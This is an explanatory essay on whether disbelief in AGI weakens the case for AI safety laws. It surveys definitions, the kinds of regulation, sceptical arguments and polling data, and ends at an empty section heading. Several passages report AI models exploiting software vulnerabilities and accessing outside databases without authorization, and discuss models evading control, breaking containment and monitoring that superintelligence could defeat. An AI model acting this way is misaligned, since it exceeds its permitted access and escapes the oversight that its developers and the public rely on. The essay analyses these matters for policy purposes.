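# Disbelief in artificial general intelligence and public support for AI safety regulation

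## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task a capable human can. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and some people are sure it never will. Legislators have begun to write laws meant to make the most advanced AI safe, and some of their most vocal supporters expect AGI or something beyond it. Do such laws still make sense to someone who is sure AGI will never exist?

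One question is whether the case for a given law still holds without relying on AGI. Another is whether people who think AGI is impossible support regulation less than others do, support different regulation, or support the same regulation for different reasons. A person can have a good reason to support a law and still not support it, so the arguments and the opinion data need separate treatment.

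*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a year of striking advances in fields from mathematics to coding. It also reports that, in the same year, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed outside databases without authorization. Someone who believes AGI will never come now has to explain what will stop such systems from doing the rest of what people do with their minds, or why doing it would not count as AGI.

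In June 2026, 52% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Because Pew asked about daily life, the figure doesn't show how many of the concerned adults expect AGI.

### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

The definition of AGI above is loose because people who use the term do not agree on a tighter one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and complain that the criteria shift whenever AI masters something that once seemed to need a human. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To score models against this definition, they split cognition into ten abilities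 worth 10% each and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but the scoring scheme still shows how someone can accept that a machine is very good at mathematics and deny that it is AGI.

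Another definition comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around, and that human cognition is not very general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up performance on them.

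Whether or not these objections are right, they create a problem for pollsters. Two respondents can both say AGI will never exist while one pictures a robot that can fix a sink and the other a program that can argue a case in court. Their answers look identical in the results. The exact wording of each poll therefore matters, and "never" may not mean the same thing in different polls.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A person can expect AGI but doubt superintelligence, for instance because they think machines will level off near human ability. Expecting superintelligence while doubting AGI is inconsistent under these definitions, since a superintelligent system would do nearly everything AGI does.

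A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, with "never" as one possible answer. Someone might think AGI more likely than not by 2045 and still give a one-in-five chance that it never comes, but they would have to pick one date in a poll that offers only a list of dates. Ordinary people's timelines tend to be longer than experts'. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked both groups about AI milestones. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

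From here on, "AGI disbelief" means the belief that AGI will never be built, for whatever reason. The reasons range from doubts about current methods to doubts about machines in general. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 does not hold this belief. "Hype scepticism" means the belief that companies and commentators overstate what AI can do or soon will do. A hype sceptic may think that AGI is thirty years away and that people who promise it next year are trying to raise their share price.

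### Three classes of regulation

What a person must believe about the future to support "AI regulation" depends heavily on the measure, so it helps to sort measures by what they act on.

Present-use rules deal with harms from AI already in use, such as fraud, discrimination, privacy loss and unsafe products. One example is the Take It Down Act, a US federal law that lets people have intimate images of themselves removed from online platforms if the images were shared without their consent. Platforms must act within 48 hours of a request, and victims can report a platform that misses the deadline to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The duty also covers deepfakes, which are digitally altered or created images, according to an FTC notice reprinted by the Hays Post (2026), a local news site.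 None of this depends on what AI will be able to do in ten years, so even someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could need the law's protection.

Developer duties apply to the makers of the most capable models and include safety testing, incident reporting and outside review. The leading American example is California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and is reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, and must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24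 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The statute uses the term "catastrophic risk" and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It ties that risk to a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A disbeliever in AGI could reasonably find evasion of control far-fetched and still worry about the weapons, because helping a malicious chemist takes expertise in chemistry, which is much less than the ability to do everything a capable human can.

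Another reason to want such a law doesn't depend on a forecast. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they know about the risks and public bodies checking it. If AGI is impossible and the risks are small, the disclosures should help to show that. This is a timeline-independent argument, meaning one that still holds if AGI is distant or impossible. New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

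Halts and bans slow, pause or forbid the development of more capable AI. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a milder bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

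*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to what most people call AGI, and much lower than the bar set above. An AGI disbeliever might be indifferent to the ban, because it forbids something they think cannot exist, yet strongly support or oppose the pause, which would apply to models that companies are building now. A poll that asks about the whole bill in one question cannot separate their views on the ban from their views on the pause.

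### Reading the survey evidence

A sample is representative when its members resemble the wider population in the ways that matter for the question. The safest way to get one is to draw people at random. Pew, for instance, recruits its panel mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses, then weights the answers to match the adult population. Anyone can sign up to an opt-in panel, and the results can be badly wrong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, it found 3%. Errors like this most distort estimates of rare opinions, so they matter for any poll in which few people say AGI will never come. If careless respondents add three points to every answer, a group of 3% doubles, while a majority hardly changes.

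Even a perfectly random sample differs a little from the population by chance, and the margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and 95% of such samples will land within that distance of the true share. With 2,140 people and a share near one half, the formula gives 2.1 percentage points. Published margins are often wider because weighting adds noise. For example, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI is developing too fast.

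The margin of error for a subgroup depends on its size. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds 100 who say AGI will never come. The margin of error on that group's support for a law is almost 10 points, and the disbelievers would have to differ from everyone else by about that much before a pollster could rule out chance, so an ordinary poll can easily miss a real difference of five points.

An association means that two things go together in the data. Even when it is not due to luck, it does not show that one causes the other. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to relate perceived risk (how much harm people expect from AI) and trust to support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. The analysis controls for gender, politics, income, education and other traits, meaning that it compares people who are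 alike on them. It still cannot show that perceived risk produces the support. People who already favour a ban may convince themselves that AI is dangerous, or some trait missing from the survey may cause both.

A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving randomly chosen respondents different information. If half read that AGI is five years away and half read that it is impossible, the two groups should be alike in everything else, on average, so a gap in their later answers comes from the text. But the experiment only measures how a few paragraphs affect someone within a few minutes, and a conviction held for twenty years may have a different effect.

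Surveys use different answer scales, so researchers often compare effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If people rate their support for regulation from 1 to 7, with an average of 5 and an SD of 1.5, and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 3.5 and 6.5. An experiment that raises support by 0.2 SD moves the average by 0.3 points. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the group with higher support would be the more supportive about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the experiment had no effect. At 0.8 SD, the figure is 71%.

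A standardised coefficient expresses an association in standard deviations (SDs). If the coefficient between perceived risk and support is 0.3, then one SD more of perceived risk goes with 0.3 SD more of support, among people who are alike on whatever else the analysis includes. The coefficient is easy to misread when the belief is a yes-or-no variable. If 10% of respondents are AGI disbelievers, the SD of that variable is 0.3, so the difference between a disbeliever and anyone else is more than three SDs. A coefficient as small as −0.06 would then mean that support is 0.2 SD lower among disbelievers than among everyone else.

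### The missing comparison

Few published studies analyse AGI disbelief and support for regulation together; most measure only one. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of what the public wants from AI rules, respondents first answered four attitude questions: whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences are, whether it needs regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others. None was about whether or when AGI would arrive. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* also does not include belief about AGI among its predictors or controls. More broadly, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyses a representative German survey, notes that "we know relatively little about how people assemble their views" on AI regulation.

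Even if people who expect AGI see more risk, and people who see more risk want more regulation, it does not follow that people who expect AGI want more regulation, though that may be true. Suppose the first correlation is 0.3 and the second is 0.4, both invented for illustration. If perceived risk were the only route from belief to support, the correlation between belief and support would be the product, 0.12. Without that assumption, it could be anything from about −0.75 to 0.99. For example, people who expect AGI might also expect it to cure diseases, and oppose rules that would delay it. A claim about disbelievers that combines two such correlations is therefore an inference, however solid the survey behind each one.

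## Five ways of doubting AGI

Someone who doubts AGI may mean at least five things. They may think that AGI is impossible in principle, that current methods cannot reach it, or that it is possible but far off. They may think that today's products and companies' claims about the future are hype. Or they may expect AI to become very capable but remain a tool that people control. A person can hold several of these positions at once, but each needs its own argument. Only the first entails disbelief in AGI, and someone who holds the last could still expect AGI next year.

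All five now have to account for what AI did in 2026. In September, mathematicians and AI models solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for its 166-page solution, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). In October the company released hundreds more mathematical results. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and a computer verified the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof with other results from the same ten days, some by a 16-year-old running an AI system from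 her laptop.

### Impossible in principle

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses their argument into three premises: to build AGI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence; that system is complex and dynamic; and nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.

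The formal core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average across many parallel runs. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the example of a gamble that is equally likely to multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any one player was likely to do.

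Machine learning depends on a related assumption, that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Training minimises a model's average error over n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. That average is a good estimate of future error only if the assumption holds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any distribution that anyone could sample, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error on future examples.

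But a system with no guarantee of success may still succeed, and people have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is wholly physical, and they say the brain can respond well to new situations without any preparation. So at least one physical system can do it, and evolution produced that system without modelling anything. They answer that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that an adequate model of a brain would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is a good reason to think nobody will copy a brain particle by particle, but a weaker reason to think nobody will build a different system that does the same work. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) similarly replies that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical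 techniques, and that a perfect model may not be needed.

Landgrebe and Smith call their claim "modal and universal": no machine will ever achieve AGI. No list of achievements short of AGI, including the 2026 record, can refute that. However, they also predict that models will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. The Riemann proof appeared six weeks after they published this in October, and it could not have been in anyone's training data because nobody had found it. They could reply that mathematics is unusually orderly, and that AGI also needs practical intelligence, the largely unconscious skill that guides everyday behaviour, for which they say no training data could exist.

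That reply protects the position by making the definition of AGI stricter. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that strong claims about AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how to evaluate them and the resources allowed. The same is true of claims that AGI is impossible. If AGI has to include a plumber's feel for a stuck valve, it may well be impossible, but we can infer little from that about whether a machine could do most office work or design a pathogen.

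### Out of reach of current methods

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between the claim that AGI is impossible in principle and doubt about current methods. It grants that thinking is a form of computation, so a thinking machine is possible in principle, but argues that no method of learning from data, present or future, could feasibly produce one.

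Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method. She needs a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance at choosing a human-like behaviour:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n measures how complex the situations are. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must beat that by a margin ε(n) that does not shrink too fast as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast way to find such programs would also give a fast way to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts noticeably better than a coin toss. Earlier work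 had shown that this second problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly that no computer could solve realistic cases. Dr. Ingenia's problem must therefore be intractable too.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof needs a learning method that works on any data a computer can generate quickly, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. If you replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the same proof implies that computers cannot learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, but they have learned to do this. Guerzhoy shows only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. Even a repaired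 proof would only be about imitating people, and a machine could do everything a capable person can do with their mind while behaving quite unlike one.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a narrower claim. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises his view that pure large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, will not become AGI unless engineers combine them with explicit rules and logic (symbolic methods). Marcus wrote of 2025, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, that many would agree the returns from making models bigger were diminishing. After OpenAI's October release, he allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the new system could be a real step toward AGI, or could have "no generality whatsoever".

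By November Marcus was calling the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but he did not change his mind about AGI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he points out that Alpöge guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else.

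The point about checking is good, because progress in mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers can't be verified automatically. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software. The use of Lean supports Marcus's view that language models need symbolic help, but it also shows that they now get it, and he himself says that AI companies have quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods. If "current methods" means pure language models, the doubt may be correct but no longer matter much, because companies now build systems that combine language models with symbolic methods. The old argument against pure language models does not apply to these combined systems.

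Even if AGI does need a new method, it could still come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. The chance of waiting at least *t* more years is then *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% in about five years. These figures are very rough, and they assume that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs, but they are enough to show that needing a new method doesn't imply a wait of decades.

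### Possible but far off

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give no date for AGI, but their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute at Columbia, 2025) contains some of the best-known arguments for expecting slow change. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement required real-world driving, and safety limited how fast developers could expand that driving. Learning about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how fast those experiments can go. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, so more research may not produce more new ideas.

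The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that because a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data AI needed, and future AI may need less. It also doubts that caution will slow adoption much, because the least cautious users determine its speed. For example, hospitals rarely adopt complex prediction tools, but one survey found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions' approval.

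The two sides of this disagreement are partly addressing different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly interested in how fast AI changes society. A machine could match human abilities in a laboratory years before hospitals or courts relied on it, so a person could accept their whole argument about adoption and still expect AGI soon.

The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the case for long timelines but don't settle it, because mathematics, unlike driving or medicine, needs no road tests or clinical trials. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and most of his colleagues thought an AI takeover in their lifetimes was a fantasy, and said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true" and that he was wrong. Narayanan has changed his view less. In *What will be left for us to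 work on?* (2026), he says the framework of the 2025 essay holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for such self-improvement, among other things (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

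### Present products and claims are hype

Hype scepticism is about what companies say and sell now, and it has a financial and a technical version. Marcus makes the financial case in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), arguing that training costs keep rising, competition pushes prices down, and profits "remain elusive". He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. All of this could be true even if the technology works extremely well.

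The technical version is that AI is less capable than its publicity suggests. Some of the best evidence for it concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that companies use to advertise new models. Landgrebe and Smith discuss SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found that 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on a newer test with private code, though its tasks were also harder.

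The 2026 record badly damages the technical version of the doubt, because memorised answers cannot explain the solution of a problem that nobody had solved. Aaronson complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics change their criteria each time AI does what they said it couldn't. He writes that people no longer have to believe in arguments and extrapolations, "but only in the front-page news". Other sceptics object that the new mathematics has no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson acknowledges that he knows of no direct applications of OpenAI's October results, but says these sceptics misunderstand how mathematical progress eventually feeds into science and technology.

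The blanket claim that AI's abilities are mostly marketing has become hard to defend. A hype sceptic can still say that a particular company is promising too much, or that AI is unreliable at ordinary work. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not make a model good at negotiating contracts.

Scepticism about AI hype can also be a reason for regulation. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of superintelligent entities misdirects public concern, and that effective regulation requires dismantling this language. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), Marcus lists deepfake pornography, phishing and disinformation among the harms AI is already doing. Those harms are a reason to regulate current uses of AI even if the industry never delivers what it promises.

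### Capable but controllable

*AI as Normal Technology* is also the main source for the view that AI will remain under human control. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who came to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it. Not every critic of AI likes the label. Watters (2026) gave educators a talk titled *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

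The argument has two parts. The first is that people can control AI without locking it up or approving its every action. They can audit a system before release, monitor it while it runs and intervene when it behaves unexpectedly. The second is that AI will not outclass people at the tasks that matter most for power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully beat trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think humans are already close to the limit of what is possible.

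The AI Futures Project sees no reason for AI's capabilities to stop at the human level. It suggests that assuming they will is like concluding that nothing can move faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest human can't. It agrees that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But precautions that stop an ordinary hacker will not stop a national intelligence agency, and the group expects superintelligence to be more like the agency. Much of the disagreement about control therefore depends on whether superintelligence is coming.

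The incidents of 2026, in which AI models got into outside systems without permission, are evidence against the view that control comes automatically. They are less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people have to work at it. If a company detects an escape and stops it, that could even be evidence that control works. A series of escapes that nobody could stop would be much harder to reconcile with their view.

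### What each position does to the case for regulation

A position undermines a measure if it removes the main reason for it. None of the five undermines rules on present uses of AI, because a victim of AI-enabled fraud loses the same money whether or not AGI is possible. Halts and bans are the easiest to undermine, and duties on developers fall in between. People's actual opinions need not follow this logic.

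| Position | Present-use rules | Developer duties | Halts and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | Stand | Stand, except duties aimed only at AGI | A ban on superintelligence has nothing to forbid; a pause needs another reason |
| Current methods cannot reach it | Stand | Stand, but may cover the wrong models | A pause on current models loses its AGI rationale; a ban on superintelligence by any method stands |
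| Possible but far off | Stand | Stand; duties aimed only at AGI can wait | An immediate halt is weakened; a later one stands |
| Products and claims are hype | Stand, often with a stronger case | Testing and disclosure stand; duties based on company forecasts are weakened | Weakened if the case rests on company forecasts |
| Capable but controllable | Stand | Stand if control depends on them | Undermined if the reason is loss of control; other reasons stand |

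California's law identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. If AGI requires a different method that needs less computing, the law could miss the first dangerous system while covering many harmless ones. That is a reason to change the threshold rather than drop the duties. Outside testing should appeal to hype sceptics because it can show whether a company is exaggerating.

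The entry on control depends on why someone thinks AI will stay controllable. Safety duties look like a waste of money to someone who thinks software is controllable by nature. But if people expect AI to stay controllable because it is audited and monitored, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, then duties to audit and monitor may help make that prediction come true.

### Two hard cases

Someone can be certain that AGI is impossible and still fear that AI will help people make weapons, because an AI needs far less than general intelligence to be expert in chemistry. Such a person has a strong reason to want duties placed on developers, and might even want to pause the development of more capable models. Landgrebe and Smith's book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, but its argument, if it works, removes only the fear of machines that rival or surpass us. It gives no reason to be less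 afraid that someone will use a narrow system to make poison.

Marcus comes close to this case, although he does not think AGI is impossible. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he says he doesn't worry much about extinction but does worry about AI-generated pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. He writes that current machines are a problem because they are too unreliable, not because they are "too smart". He wants a pause until they can be trusted, and opposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. A survey that recorded only his low estimate of extinction risk would give a poor idea of his views on regulation.

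Conversely, someone may expect AGI within a few years and think it will be harmless. Despite believing in AGI, that person may have less reason to support developer duties or a halt than the person who fears weapons. They might see regulation mainly as a way to lose a race. Sinha reports that Donald Trump told the UN in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Trump was treating the technology as a prize, though the remark doesn't show that he thinks it harmless.

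Someone who expects AGI to be harmless may mean that it will do what its users tell it. This is the fifth position, and it leaves plenty to regulate, because an obedient machine will also obey a fraudster. Someone who means that AGI will refuse to hurt anyone, whoever gives the orders, holds none of the five positions but still has little reason to want safety laws for it. They could support rules for the less trustworthy systems that people use until then.

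## How many people think AGI will never come

Published estimates of how many people think AI will never match or surpass humans range from about one in ten to more than seven in ten. Some of that spread comes from surveying different countries in different years, but much of it comes from differences in what respondents were asked to imagine, whether they could answer "not sure", and whether they were asked if something will happen or when.

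### A Swedish majority for "never"

The highest figure is from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey online or on paper, and 1,026 (about 25%) did so between June and October 2024. The question closest to AGI was whether AI development would produce machines able to do "all types of jobs as well as humans". Respondents could answer only that it will or that it will not. Those who chose "will" then picked one of six periods, from less than a year to more than 20 years. Five other questions had the same form.

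| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Very large improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines that humans cannot control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
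| Computers or robots that do all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

Only 28.4% of respondents expected AI that can do every job, while 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 5.5% of them, about 50 people, expected uncontrollable superintelligence but said AI would never do every job. The share would be this low only if everyone who expected AI to do every job also expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and it could be much higher.

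The question about jobs sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, which helps explain the apparent contradiction. It covers roofing and hairdressing as well as mental work, and some people may doubt that a machine could ever be as good a priest or nanny as a human, however intelligent it was. A machine could escape human control without being able to do every job.

Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that this wording made their respondents more sceptical. They point to a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Asking instead about the automation of all occupations moved the 50% date to 2116, 69 years later.

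The answer format probably raised the figure too. People with no view had to guess or leave the question blank, and people who thought AGI slightly less likely than not had to choose "will not". The 71.6% therefore includes an unknown number of people who were not confident in their answer.

### Expecting a lot from AI without AGI

Most of the Swedes who said AI will "never" be able to do every job still expected it to have important effects. Of all respondents, 71.6% said "never" and 82.6% expected very significant medical advances from AI, so at least 54.2% held both views (71.6 + 82.6 − 100). Similarly, at least 12.5% said "never" but expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment.

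Fors Connolly and colleagues also looked for types of respondent, using latent class analysis, a method that sorts people into groups whose members tend to give similar answers. They left out the question about jobs because, unlike the others, it is neither clearly good nor clearly bad news. They found three groups:

- Optimists (46.7%) nearly all expected medical advances, and 60% expected better living standards. About one in five expected mass unemployment, and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
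- Ambivalents (42.2%) mostly expected medical advances too, but 70% expected mass unemployment, 69% expected serious damage to democracy and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Sceptics (11.2%) expected little of AI either way. A third expected medical advances, 28% expected damage to democracy, 8% expected mass unemployment and none expected better living standards.

The sceptics are far too few to account for the 71.6% who said "never". Even if every sceptic gave that answer, disbelievers from the other two groups must make up about 60% of the sample. An ambivalent who thinks AGI will never come may still want regulation because they fear for their job and for democracy, while a sceptic has less reason to want any rules. This is an inference, because Fors Connolly and colleagues did not relate these beliefs to support for regulation.

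People with higher education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had 2.78 times the odds. The sceptics therefore do not look much like the academics who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. A small group that expects little of AI may include many people who have not thought much about it.

### Majorities for opposite predictions

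In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". But 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it.

The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely. Some of them may have been consistent, because AI could get out of control without outthinking anyone, as computer viruses do, although the prediction tied the loss of control to AI's intellect. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and someone who gave each outcome a 40% chance might use it for both. Only 22% and 25% called the two predictions "very likely", so there may be nobody who said this about both.

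Another explanation is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. Majorities rated all five predictions likely, including that AI would help solve problems like cancer and climate change (60%) and that it would destroy humanity (53%). Suppose the predictions about surpassing humans and escaping control were exact opposites. If 24% of people called everything likely, 37% sincerely believed only the first and 39% sincerely believed only the second, the poll would show exactly 61% and 63%. Real respondents are less tidy, but in this example 61% appear to believe the first prediction when only 37% sincerely do.

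The statement that AI will never surpass us is also flawed because it joins two claims. Someone who is sure that AI will keep improving, but has no opinion on whether it will surpass us, may well agree with the whole statement.

Many people have never needed an opinion on these questions, so when a pollster asks, they form one from whatever comes to mind. A statement about the limits of machines brings different things to mind than one about losing control of them. In a YouGov (2026) poll five months later, 45% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, fewer than the 53% who had called the destruction of humanity likely. The later poll let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, which may explain part of the gap. Still, anyone with a settled belief that AI will probably destroy humanity would presumably be concerned about it.

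The same YouGov poll asked how likely AI was to eventually become more intelligent than people, with answers from "it already is" to "not likely at all". Only 27% doubted it (13% chose "not very likely" and 14% "not likely at all"). Leaving out the 19% who were not sure raises the doubters' share to 33%, far below 61%. YouGov (2025) had asked the same question a year earlier, in March 2025, and found that 24% doubted it. The wording and answer options are much more likely to explain most of the difference than a swing in public opinion towards disbelief in October and back by spring.

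The October poll's best measure of AGI disbelief is another of its predictions, that AI "will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can", which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. Of those polled, 36% thought this unlikely, about half the share of Swedes who ruled out AI that does every job. Only 10% said it was not likely at all. Agreement bias would make both figures too low and the 61% too high.

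At least a quarter of respondents said it was likely that AI would do any intellectual task and also likely that it would never surpass human intelligence. They may think that machines will level off near human ability, or that intelligence involves more than performing tasks. It would be wrong to count everyone in the 61% as an AGI disbeliever, because these people expect AGI and doubt only superintelligence.

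### Asking "when" instead of "whether"

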